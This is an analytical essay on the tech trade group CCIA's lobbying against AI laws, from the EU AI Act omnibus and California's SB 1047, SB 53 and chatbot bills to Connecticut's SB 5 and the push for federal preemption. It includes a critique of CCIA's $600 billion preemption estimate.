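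The deal gave companies four extra months to mark the output of existing AI systems, less than the six the Commission had first proposed. CCIA had asked for AI-generated text to stay exempt until someone found a reliable way to mark it, since research on this was still at an early stage, but the law includes text. In *AI Omnibus* (2026), its response to the deal, CCIA Europe complained that companies would have "almost no time to comply by 2 August". This was true for new systems, but CCIA left out the extra four months for existing ones.

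CCIA argued that a system's risk depends on its use, not on the size of the company that makes it. That is true, but the relief for small firms exists because the same paperwork costs them proportionally more, so extending it to Amazon would defeat its purpose.

In May, CCIA objected when negotiators put back a registration duty that the Commission had proposed to drop. The Commission had already made that proposal when CCIA sent its requests in January, which did not include registration. The duty applies to companies that decide for themselves that a system on the high-risk list is not high-risk, an exception CCIA had welcomed in 2023. Without a public register, outsiders would have trouble finding out which companies had done so. Daniel Leufer of the digital rights group Access Now called the proposal to drop the duty the Act's "biggest, most ridiculous loophole". The law still requires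 companies to register, but with fewer details.

The Omnibus did not postpone enforcement of the GPAI duties. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information, test models itself, order changes and impose fines, as Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains. It can also have a model withdrawn from the market. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the Commission plans to start with what it calls technical compliance dialogues and to use the new powers when those are not enough.

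## California's SB 1047

CCIA tried to stop California's Senate Bill 1047 in 2024, whereas in Brussels it mostly tried to soften a law that was likely to pass. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote the bill to prevent catastrophes involving the largest AI models. The Assembly approved it by 49 votes to 15, according to *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, published by his office, and the Senate gave final approval a day later, on August 29.

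### What the final bill required

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered AI models whose training took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million worth of computing. It also covered models made by fine-tuning a covered model (training it further on new data) if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost over $10 million. From 2027, a state agency would set the computation thresholds, but the dollar amounts would stay in the law and rise with inflation.

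The bill targeted "critical harm", which included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It also included mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage caused by cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, or by a model that, with little human oversight, did something that would be a crime if a person did it. Other harms of comparable severity also counted.

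Under the bill, a developer had to secure a covered model against theft and misuse, be able to shut it down, and write a safety plan before training it. The plan had to explain how the developer would test for critical harm and when it would shut the model down. The developer had to follow the plan and publish it, but could remove trade secrets and anything dangerous. Before release, the developer had to test the model and take reasonable care to prevent critical harm. It could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. From 2026, the developer had to hire an outside auditor every year.

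Companies that run very large computing clusters also had duties when a customer used enough computing to train a covered model. They had to record who the customer was and how it paid, assess whether the customer intended to train such a model, and be able to shut down the customer's work.

The attorney general could sue over violations. If a violation caused death, injury or property damage, or posed an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, or 30% for a repeat violation. For a model that took $100 million of computing to train, the maximum would be $10 million, then $30 million. Operators of computing clusters could be fined up to $50,000 for a first violation.

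### CCIA's part in the opposition

CCIA opposed the bill by March 26, 2024, when it joined a letter from the California Chamber of Commerce to the Senate Judiciary Committee (CalChamber, 2024). Under the bill as it then stood, developers were to rule out hazardous capabilities before training a model. The signatories called this a catch-22, because a developer can't test a model it hasn't trained. They also objected to the threat of perjury charges, a new state office for frontier models, and a clause covering any model that performed as well as one above the bill's threshold. In May the same groups and two others wrote again, in a letter posted by the software trade group SIIA (2024). They dismissed the main amendment made by then as "a distinction without a difference".

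By the end of August lawmakers had removed all four provisions, although a new board and an existing agency took over some of the office's powers. CCIA still opposed the bill. Khara Boender, its state policy director, said in a statement from CCIA (2024) that the bill's goals were "well-intentioned, but poorly informed and ill-executed". She, rather than Schruers, also spoke for the association after the veto.

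On September 6, CCIA was one of 14 signatories to a letter asking Governor Gavin Newsom to veto SB 1047. CalChamber (2024) wrote the letter, reusing much of its *Floor Alert* (2024), which had urged legislators two weeks earlier to vote against the bill. CCIA did not sign an earlier veto letter organized by Chamber of Progress, another tech trade group. NetChoice, CCIA's partner in several lawsuits, did sign that one (Chamber of Progress, *Tech Coalition Urges Newsom to Veto AI Bill*, 2024).

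### Did developers have to guarantee safety?

CCIA mainly objected that the bill held developers responsible for "unforeseen uses of technology" instead of punishing the people who misuse it. In the veto request, CalChamber compared the bill to making an engine designer guarantee that nobody would put the engine in a dangerous car, and then holding the designer automatically liable for any harm.

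The bill required no such guarantee. It required reasonable care, a familiar legal standard based roughly on what a sensible person would have done in the same position. A court could consider the quality of the developer's safety plan, whether the developer followed it, and how it compared with the plans of developers with similarly powerful models. The journalist Lovely noted in *Lies and deception* that even earlier versions of the bill had required only "reasonable assurance" and had specified that this did not mean certainty. Lovely was answering the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, but the point also applies to the veto request.

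CalChamber had a better point about models that other people modify. Its example was a third party that fine-tunes a model on weapons data the original developer had left out. Under the bill, anyone whose fine-tuning crossed both thresholds became the developer of a new covered model and took on the duties for it. Below that level, the original developer was still responsible, according to *Guide to SB 1047* by the blogger thezvi. The wording was muddled, because the bill's definition of a derivative model seems to leave out copies that cost less than $10 million to fine-tune. But the developer's tests had to address the risks of later modifications anyway. This would have been a real burden, though only the original developer can test a model before anyone else has a copy.

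### Open models and customer checks

CalChamber also claimed that the liability would stop developers from openly releasing large models for anyone to download and change. Some critics feared the shutdown duty most, since developers can't switch off copies on other people's computers. The final bill solved this by requiring developers to shut down only the models they control.

Reasonable care is harder to show for an open model, because users can remove its safeguards and the developer can't take it back. If tests showed that a model could help someone make a biological weapon, its developer might have had to keep it closed. Developers could still have released most other models openly, so CalChamber exaggerated. But business lobbies weren't the only groups worried. On August 8, before the last major amendments, Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face (2024) told Wiener that the bill needed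 changes to avoid harming the open-source community. Mozilla is a CCIA member, but EleutherAI is a nonprofit research group.

The complaint about customer checks was weaker. CalChamber said the checks would violate customers' privacy, drive customers to foreign cloud providers, and force operators to predict whether a customer meant to "deploy a covered model". It had used the same quotation in March, but the final bill said "train" instead of "deploy", and far fewer customers train such models. The checks also applied only to customers using enough computing to train a covered model, and very few private individuals spend $100 million on computing. Operators could ask a corporate customer for company contact details instead of a named person's. As a large cloud provider, Amazon had a direct interest in avoiding the checks.

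### Harms, thresholds and Washington

CalChamber argued that the definition of "critical harm" was too broad because it included automated phishing campaigns, in which software sends fraudulent messages to steal passwords or money. Phishing could count only if it caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. The clause on other harms of "comparable severity" was vaguer and would have been a better example.

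CalChamber's strongest argument was that computing power and cost are poor measures of danger, so cheaper and more efficient models could continue to cause critical harm "unchecked". The state agency could have lowered the computation threshold, but not the $100 million one. A dangerous model that cost $20 million to train from scratch would therefore have stayed outside the law until the legislature changed it. However, this argument supports covering more models, and the signatories were asking Newsom to cover none. The cost threshold would also have exempted most of the startups that they said the bill would hurt from its direct duties.

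They also argued that AI safety was a federal matter and that the federal government was already acting. They cited President Biden's executive order on AI, companies' voluntary commitments to the White House, and new guidance from the US AI Safety Institute. None of these was an act of Congress. A president can revoke an executive order, and companies can ignore guidance. The bill also left room for federal rules. It required the state's guidance to be consistent with the institute's, and it did not apply where federal law preempted it.

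The signatories did say they would support a California executive order or bill the next year, perhaps one that built on the institute's standards.

### Wiener, Hinton and Anthropic

Senator Scott Wiener told reporters that SB 1047 was a "reasonable, light-touch bill", according to Fortune (2024). In his office's *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*, he said it wrote into law promises that the largest AI companies had already made. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the most cited AI researchers and formerly at Google, called the bill "a very sensible approach" and wanted legislation "with real teeth". The companies were split. Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) listed Google, Meta and OpenAI as opponents, and Anthropic and Elon Musk as cautious supporters.

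Anthropic (2024) gave the most detailed judgment of any company the bill would have covered. Lawmakers had adopted many of the amendments Anthropic asked for. On August 21 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to Newsom that the bill's benefits now "likely outweigh its costs", though the company was not certain. He liked that the bill required developers to publish safety plans, because some had no plan and nothing stopped the others from misleading the public about theirs.

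Amodei took nearly the opposite view from CCIA on liability. He thought developers should share responsibility for foreseeable misuse, because this would give them a reason to write plans that work. He agreed with CalChamber that the customer checks were a problem, but expected the burden to be manageable if the state was sensible about it. He also worried about the attorney general's power to go to court before any harm occurred. He wrote that the federal government might in theory handle catastrophic risks best, but he doubted that Congress would act in time.

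Anthropic already had a safety plan of the kind the bill required, so complying would probably have been cheaper for it than for competitors without one. Its support for the bill is still good evidence that a frontier developer could operate under the rules.

### The veto

Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. In his message, Newsom (2024) agreed with the veto request on two main points. He wrote that smaller, specialized models might prove as dangerous as the ones the bill covered, so the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that it applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system, whether or not anyone used the system in a high-risk setting. This second objection is close to CCIA's complaint that the bill regulated the technology instead of its harmful uses. It applies poorly to catastrophic risks, though, because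 a model doesn't have to run in a hospital or a power plant to help someone make a weapon.

Newsom disagreed with the signatories about how urgent the problem was and who should deal with it. They had written that the threats "in no way appear to be imminent". He said he disagreed with people who saw no problem to solve, and that California could not wait for a major catastrophe. He thought a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did not act. He did not mention open models, customers' privacy or developers' liability for what others do. Liability was CCIA's stated reason for opposing the bill, so there is little sign that its main argument persuaded him.

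CCIA (2024) commended Newsom and noted that it had asked for the veto. But many others had made similar arguments. *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill* (Brice, 2024) reported that Nancy Pelosi, eight other California Democrats in Congress, OpenAI, and the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li opposed the bill. Newsom then chose Li to help lead a group on future rules. He had also warned against over-regulation at a Berkeley event earlier that year, and the signatories quoted him. He may have used their argument about thresholds or heard it from someone else.

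Senator Scott Wiener said in his office's statement, *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, that he would have welcomed Newsom's criticisms while there was still time to change the bill.

### SB 53

Li's working group published its report in June 2025, and Wiener put some of its recommendations into a narrower bill, SB 53. Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after the veto. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* described SB 53 as the first enforceable US framework for the most advanced AI systems.

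| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (law) |
|---|---|---|
| Main threshold | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million in training costs | Over 10^26 operations; full duties only for developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue |
| Safety plan | Must meet a duty of reasonable care | Must explain how the developer handles catastrophic risks, with no set standard |
| Release of a dangerous model | Banned if the risk is unreasonable | No ban |
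| Outside audits | Yearly from 2026 | None |
| Shutdown and customer checks | Both | Neither |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Highest fine | 10% of the cost of training computation, then 30% | $1 million per violation |

SB 53 kept protections for whistleblowers and a plan for a public computing cluster for researchers. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), lawmakers also narrowed the bill to address opponents' concerns. They dropped audits that would have started in 2030, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million, and cut the highest fine from $10 million. These changes are better evidence of influence than the veto message, although the influence was that of the opponents as a group.

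CCIA, CalChamber and TechNet, another tech trade group, opposed SB 53 unless lawmakers amended it further. They welcomed the changes so far but wanted at least 60 days to fix violations, stronger protection for trade secrets, and a clear statement that developers were not responsible for models that unrelated companies had substantially modified. They complained of a $1 million fine for "a possible paperwork error", but that was the maximum, and the amount depended on how serious the violation was.

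The three groups' first objection was that SB 53 focused on large developers, when small ones like China's DeepSeek could also build risky models. The working group had made the same point about company size. They also wrote that SB 53 covered models above the computation threshold "only if" the developer had at least $500 million in revenue, but smaller developers above that threshold still had to publish a basic report on each model and report serious incidents. A year earlier, all three groups had signed the veto request, which warned that SB 1047 would hurt startups.

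After Newsom signed the law, CCIA repeated its objection about small developers in *An Examination of California and New York Policy on Regulating Frontier AI* (2025). In the same article, it argued against compulsory outside audits, saying that even the EU did not require them and that developers could choose internal assessments under the EU's code of practice. CCIA's Brussels office had spent months complaining that drafts of that code imposed external assessments.

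## Other state AI bills and the campaign for one federal rule

SB 1047 and SB 53 were about how a few companies build the largest models. Many other state bills cover finished products such as chatbots and hiring tools, which matter to more of CCIA's members. CCIA fights these bills one at a time while asking Congress to override state AI laws.

### Chatbots and children in California

AB 1064, a 2025 bill by Assemblymember Bauer-Kahan, covered companion chatbots, which imitate a lasting human relationship. Companies could not offer one to a child unless it was "not foreseeably capable" of certain harmful things, according to Steptoe's *State AI Legislative Tracker* (2026).

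CCIA led the campaign against AB 1064, though it had been one of many signatories in the campaign against SB 1047. Its state policy manager Aodhan Downey signed CCIA's *AB 1064 (Bauer-Kahan) Leading Ethical AI Development (LEAD) for Kids Veto Request* (2025) on behalf of five groups, including CalChamber and TechNet.

The coalition argued that the bill would violate children's First Amendment right to receive information, citing the Supreme Court's 2011 ruling against California's ban on selling violent video games to minors. This was its best argument, because the bill would have kept even 17-year-olds from using some chatbots available to adults. But the comparison is imperfect because a companion chatbot, unlike a mostly scripted game, makes up its replies to a particular child and could encourage that child to do something dangerous.

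The coalition also said the definition might cover nearly every chatbot. The definition required a chatbot to simulate a humanlike relationship, remember earlier conversations, ask unprompted "emotion-based" questions and keep up a dialogue on personal matters. The bill did not define "emotion-based", which was a flaw. But the coalition stretched the point by suggesting that a bot asking whether a user needs anything is asking about an emotion, namely desire. It also used a tech support chatbot as an example, even though it had thanked Bauer-Kahan earlier in the same letter for excluding customer service bots.

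The coalition based its argument about age verification on the word "foreseeably". Developers can foresee that some children will lie about their age, so the coalition expected them either to check everyone's age, which would reduce privacy, or to keep their chatbots out of California. The bill would also have let developers comply by making their chatbots safe enough for children, in which case they would not have needed to know anyone's age. How practical this was would have depended on how strictly courts read "not foreseeably capable", since no developer can rule out every bad reply.

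AB 1064 also let people sue companies themselves instead of leaving enforcement to the state. The coalition warned that lawyers would exploit the vague wording and that the risk of lawsuits would chill innovation. The warning about lawyers is plausible, but without private lawsuits, a family whose child was harmed would depend on state officials to take up the case. CCIA has had some success opposing such provisions elsewhere. According to its *State Landscape Artificial Intelligence* (2025), it worked with New Hampshire legislators that year to remove a similar right to sue from HB 143, another chatbot bill.

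The coalition's weakest argument was about money. It warned that in the worst case California would lose between $2.7 billion and $40 billion a year in taxes. It got these figures by applying forecasts that AI will add between 1% and 15% to GDP to the state's $266 billion in tax revenue. For the loss to be that large, a bill about children's companion chatbots would have had to deprive California of the whole benefit of AI. In a milder scenario, where 2,000 AI jobs left the state, the coalition estimated a loss of about $44 million a year. But a company could not escape the bill by moving its engineers to Nevada, because the bill covered what companies offered to children in California.

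The coalition acknowledged that Bauer-Kahan had improved the bill, but the two sides never agreed on the rest. Newsom vetoed it because he thought it was too broad, which was also one of the coalition's main complaints. He did sign SB 243, a narrower chatbot bill that CCIA had also opposed. It includes reporting duties about conversations on self-harm.

The veto did little to stop such laws elsewhere. Tech Policy Press' *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (2026) counted 14 states that had enacted laws on companion chatbots or similar products that year. Republicans fully controlled the government in eight of them and Democrats in six.

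### Connecticut's SB 5

Connecticut's SB 5 covers much more. Holland & Knight's *Connecticut Enacts Comprehensive AI Legislation* (2026) lists the law's main subjects as employment decisions, AI companions and the safety of frontier models. Employers have new obligations when they use software whose output is a "substantial factor" in decisions about workers, according to a summary on Mondaq, a site for legal articles. The version legislators considered in March also required companion chatbots to show users a notice at the start of a conversation and every hour after that. It required the chatbots' operators to make reasonable efforts to detect certain kinds of "ideation", presumably including suicidal thoughts, and required AI-generated content to be "marked and detectable".

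Kyle Sepe, who handles the northeastern states for CCIA, opposed the bill in testimony for a hearing on March 4. CCIA (2026) said, without quoting the definitions, that terms such as "frontier developer" would cover customer service chats and workplace software. The similar term in SB 53 covers only companies that train the very largest models, so it excludes a shop that just has a chatbot on its website.

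Sepe also asked for rules that were both flexible and specific, which is hard because a rule that adapts to new technology will always leave companies with some uncertainty. In favor of flexibility, he argued that if legislators had written detailed rules about two-factor authentication, they might have blocked passkeys, a newer and safer way to log in. That is a good argument against detailed technical rules. But he also complained that the bill did not specify whether a mark on AI content had to be visible or could be hidden in the file. He even objected to a clause that took account of cost and "the generally acknowledged state of the art", because these change over time.

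He was more convincing about privacy. He warned that companies might monitor conversations more closely and keep more data to find users at risk. A chatbot has to process every message anyway, but storing the results or showing them to staff would be a further intrusion. He also predicted that operators would verify users' ages, and cited a 2022 review by the French data protection authority, which found no method that was reliable, available to everyone and respectful of privacy.

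The committee approved a revised bill on March 16, according to the Connecticut General Assembly's *Joint Favorable Report* (2026). The House gave final approval on May 1. On May 7 Sepe asked Governor Ned Lamont to veto it, warning that "SB 5 risks creating a fragmented regulatory environment". He had used the same sentence as a heading in March. Lamont signed the bill on May 27.

CCIA also lost in New York. It testified against the RAISE Act, a law on frontier models, and asked for a veto, arguing that the law would make developers "liable for outcomes outside of their control" (CCIA, 2025). In Colorado, it testified in August 2025 during a special session to reconsider the state's 2024 AI Act. Colorado replaced that law in May 2026 with a weaker one based on notices, after xAI and the Justice Department sued (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase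 State AI*, 2026).

### Existing law and the patchwork

CCIA set out its case for federal preemption in October 2025, when the White House asked which rules were holding back AI. In *Comments of Computer & Communications Industry Association*, CCIA lawyer Joshua Landau argued that existing laws can deal with most problems, such as discrimination and unsafe products, because these also occur without AI. He added that every new set of state rules raises developers' costs and makes it harder for new companies to start.

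The first argument works well for some harms. If an employer uses software that rejects older applicants, age discrimination law already applies. The argument works less well for catastrophic risks, because suing a developer after a disaster is a poor substitute for making it test the model first. SB 53 also makes a developer publish a safety plan, which ordinary consumer protection law does not require.

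Landau conceded that CCIA had "not identified specific regulations that are already in effect" with negative effects on AI development. He was mostly concerned about future laws, although he also named new California privacy rules that let people opt out of some automated decisions.

CCIA's counts of the state AI laws passed in 2025 differ. Landau wrote that CCIA had tracked more than 1,100 proposed AI laws in the 2025 sessions and that nearly 200 had passed. A month later its chief economist, Trevor Wagener, counted 1,134 bills and 131 laws. Landau used CCIA's own list, while Wagener used data that the National Conference of State Legislatures had last updated on July 10, so his total left out later laws, including SB 53 and SB 243. Landau may also have counted bills that passed a legislature but that a governor later vetoed, such as AB 1064. The timing probably explains much of the gap,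 but neither explained how they decided what to count.

Neither number is a good measure of the burden on companies. The University of Florida's *Mapping State AI Regulation in 2025* found that the most common subject of that year's bills was the government's own use of AI, with 223 bills. CCIA's list of bill types also includes study groups, which CCIA supports. *State Technology Policy Report 2025*, by Brennen, Mohammed and colleagues, found that states were avoiding broad technology laws and passing narrower ones.

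In January 2026 CCIA's Brian McMillan signed a coalition letter to Congress, Americans for Prosperity's *Urging Federal Preemption of Certain State Laws and Regulations* (2026), which asked for a temporary override of some state AI laws. The signatories complained that state laws form a costly patchwork and that a few states might "effectively" set standards for the whole country. The second problem would partly offset the first, because if companies everywhere follow California's rules, they have one standard, even if they dislike it. The patchwork is most costly when laws conflict, so that obeying the strictest one is not enough.

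### The $600 billion estimate

In CCIA's *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025), Wagener estimated that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion from 2026 through 2035. He wrote that the savings could pay for a $2,500 check to every adult citizen, with $3 billion left over.

The smaller part of the estimate is $39 billion in cheaper contracts. The government would spend about $1.3 trillion over ten years on consultants, accountants and other professional services. In a CCIA survey, workers who use AI said it makes them 15% more productive on average. Wagener assumed that preemption would raise adoption by 20%, multiplied the two figures to get a 3% gain, and took 3% of $1.3 trillion. The 3% figure is correct only if an extra fifth of all the workers start using AI. If 40% used it already and adoption rose by a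 fifth, to 48%, the gain would be 1.2% and the saving about $16 billion.

The other $561 billion is extra tax revenue. Wagener started from a forecast by Penn Wharton, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, that AI will raise GDP by 1.5% by 2035. That would be about $660 billion in 2035 alone. The federal government collects about 17.3% of GDP, so it would receive another $114 billion that year. Adding the smaller gains from earlier years gives $561 billion.

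But the forecast estimated the effect of AI, and Wagener credited all of it to preemption. His figures hold only if AI would add nothing to the economy through 2035 without a federal override. He wrote only that adoption would "likely slow significantly" without preemption and that most of the gains would come later. His survey figure also shows workers already benefiting from AI while state laws are in force.

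The total falls quickly if preemption causes only part of AI's gains. The table varies only that share and keeps his $39 billion for contracts.

| Share of AI's gains that depends on preemption | Extra tax revenue | Total saving |
|---|---|---|
| All (Wagener's estimate) | $561 billion | $600 billion |
| Half | $281 billion | $320 billion |
| One fifth | $112 billion | $151 billion |
| One tenth | $56 billion | $95 billion |

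One fifth is closest to the 20% that Wagener assumed for contracts, though he gave no evidence for that number either. Even the last row is a lot of money, but it assumes that state laws noticeably slow adoption, which Wagener never measured. He also left out any benefits of the state laws, such as fewer people harmed by chatbots.

Wagener called the estimate conservative because he used the lowest of four leading forecasts. Two months earlier, CCIA's letter on AB 1064 had cited a lower forecast, of 1%, by the economist Daron Acemoglu. In CCIA's *A Federal Fiscal Case for Pre-Empting Discriminatory State AI Rules* (May 2025), Wagener had put the saving at up to $269 billion. He assumed a 20% rise in adoption both times. His later total was more than twice as large, mainly because he switched from a fixed yearly gain in GDP to one that grows every year.

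### From the moratorium to the FRONTIER Act

Wagener wrote the May version while Congress was considering a large budget bill that included a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. The moratorium's supporters renamed it a "temporary pause", cut it to five years and tied it to federal broadband money, according to the Institute for Law & AI. On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from the bill. The Cato Institute's *States Remain AI Regulatory Leader* reports that Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican, had objected that Congress should not stop states from protecting children before it passed protections of its own. The November estimate came out as Republicans considered adding preemption to the annual defense bill, an attempt that also failed.

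President Trump then tried to act without Congress. In an executive order on December 11, 2025, he told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also cut off some broadband funds to states with "onerous" AI laws. Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), replied that a president has no authority to "eliminate" state laws. The order did not strike down any state laws, though the Justice Department's suit may have helped persuade Colorado to rewrite its AI law.

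In a framework published on March 20, 2026, the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". Schruers said the framework "underscores the urgency of advancing U.S. leadership in artificial intelligence" (CCIA, 2026). He also warned that an overly restrictive approach "may invite legal challenge". He did not mention preemption in his short statement. Four days earlier, CCIA (2026) had endorsed Senators Young and Cantwell's Future of AI Innovation Act (S. 3952), which would promote AI research, technical standards and cooperation between government and industry. CCIA mentions no new duties for developers in its summary of the bill.

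In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page draft that combined safety rules with a three-year ban on state laws about AI development (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). In *Congress Should Do Something*, the legal researcher Bullock (2026) called the draft the best federal framework for frontier safety so far, but thought its preemption of state laws was broad enough to make the draft harmful overall.

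The two introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on July 23. Rep. Lori Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains how its duties grow with the developer:

| Developer | Main duties |
|---|---|
| Any that trains a model with over 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new model and report serious incidents |
| Large: over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion spent on AI development in three years | Also publish and follow a safety plan, with a yearly independent audit |
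| Very large: over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion spent | Also hire a licensed outside organization to assess its safety measures continuously |

Fines could reach $1 million per violation per day, compared with a maximum of $1 million per violation under SB 53. The Secretary of Commerce could also suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. In return, states could not impose new catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audit or incident reporting duties on developers. The sponsors were targeting SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a new Illinois law that requires audits.

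The bill would have given CCIA little of what it wanted. It would have left in place state laws that protect minors, laws on how companies use AI, and general laws such as consumer protection, so a bill like AB 1064 and SB 5's rules for employers could probably have survived. CCIA would also have had to accept audits, which it had opposed in California and Brussels. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) noted that CCIA was not among the nine organizations Trahan's office quoted praising the bill.

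On November 19, after the Democrats won the House, Trahan released a summary of a new version with "floor preemption", which would override state laws weaker than the federal one but leave more protective laws in force. She has not published the full text. The July bill is still in committee and will expire with this Congress in January unless it passes first.

### Would CCIA accept a floor?

Landau had rejected the idea in October 2025. He wrote that a federal floor with "no ceiling above" would produce the same "regulatory morass" that preemption was supposed to prevent.

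Schruers sounded more flexible at a panel in Washington on December 1, 2026. "Preemption for its own sake is not really an objective," he said, according to *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026). He said the real question was whether the country had "a harmonized national approach or not". He avoided saying whether CCIA would accept a federal floor. It would be hard to call a floor harmonized if California and New York could each add their own rules, so I doubt CCIA's position has changed much. The same day, *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year* (Jones, 2026) quoted CCIA's state policy director, Megan Stokes, calling for "a consistent national approach".

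Schruers gave a better example of conflicting laws than Wagener had. Some online safety laws require companies to verify ages, while others restrict the personal information they can use to do so. He also warned that small companies might leave states where compliance was too difficult. He said lawmakers first had to decide what an audit would measure, and suggested using standards from bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization. This is a reasonable condition, and he was less hostile to audits than CCIA had been in its earlier statements.

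Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative from Utah, argued on the panel that states had acted because Congress had not. He called them "laboratories of democracy" that can test ideas for Congress to copy. He wanted the federal government to handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines, and the states to keep control of children's safety, deepfakes and fraud. He also opposed freezing state laws for three years, which he called "a lifetime in AI".

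Butler, the third panelist, agreed that a federal law could bring consistency, but wanted Congress to match the strongest state protections. If it did, states would have less reason to add their own. Courts could resolve direct contradictions under the ordinary rule that federal law overrides conflicting state law. That rule would not solve Schruers's example, though, if two states' laws contradicted each other and Congress had not legislated on age verification.

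Fiefia's division of the work makes more sense to me than a general override. A developer usually trains one model for the whole country, so fifty different safety plans would be wasteful. A chatbot company can more easily change a notice or a setting for users in one state. But most of the state bills that CCIA has fought concern products like chatbots, so a federal law limited to frontier models would leave CCIA with much of the same lobbying to do in the states.
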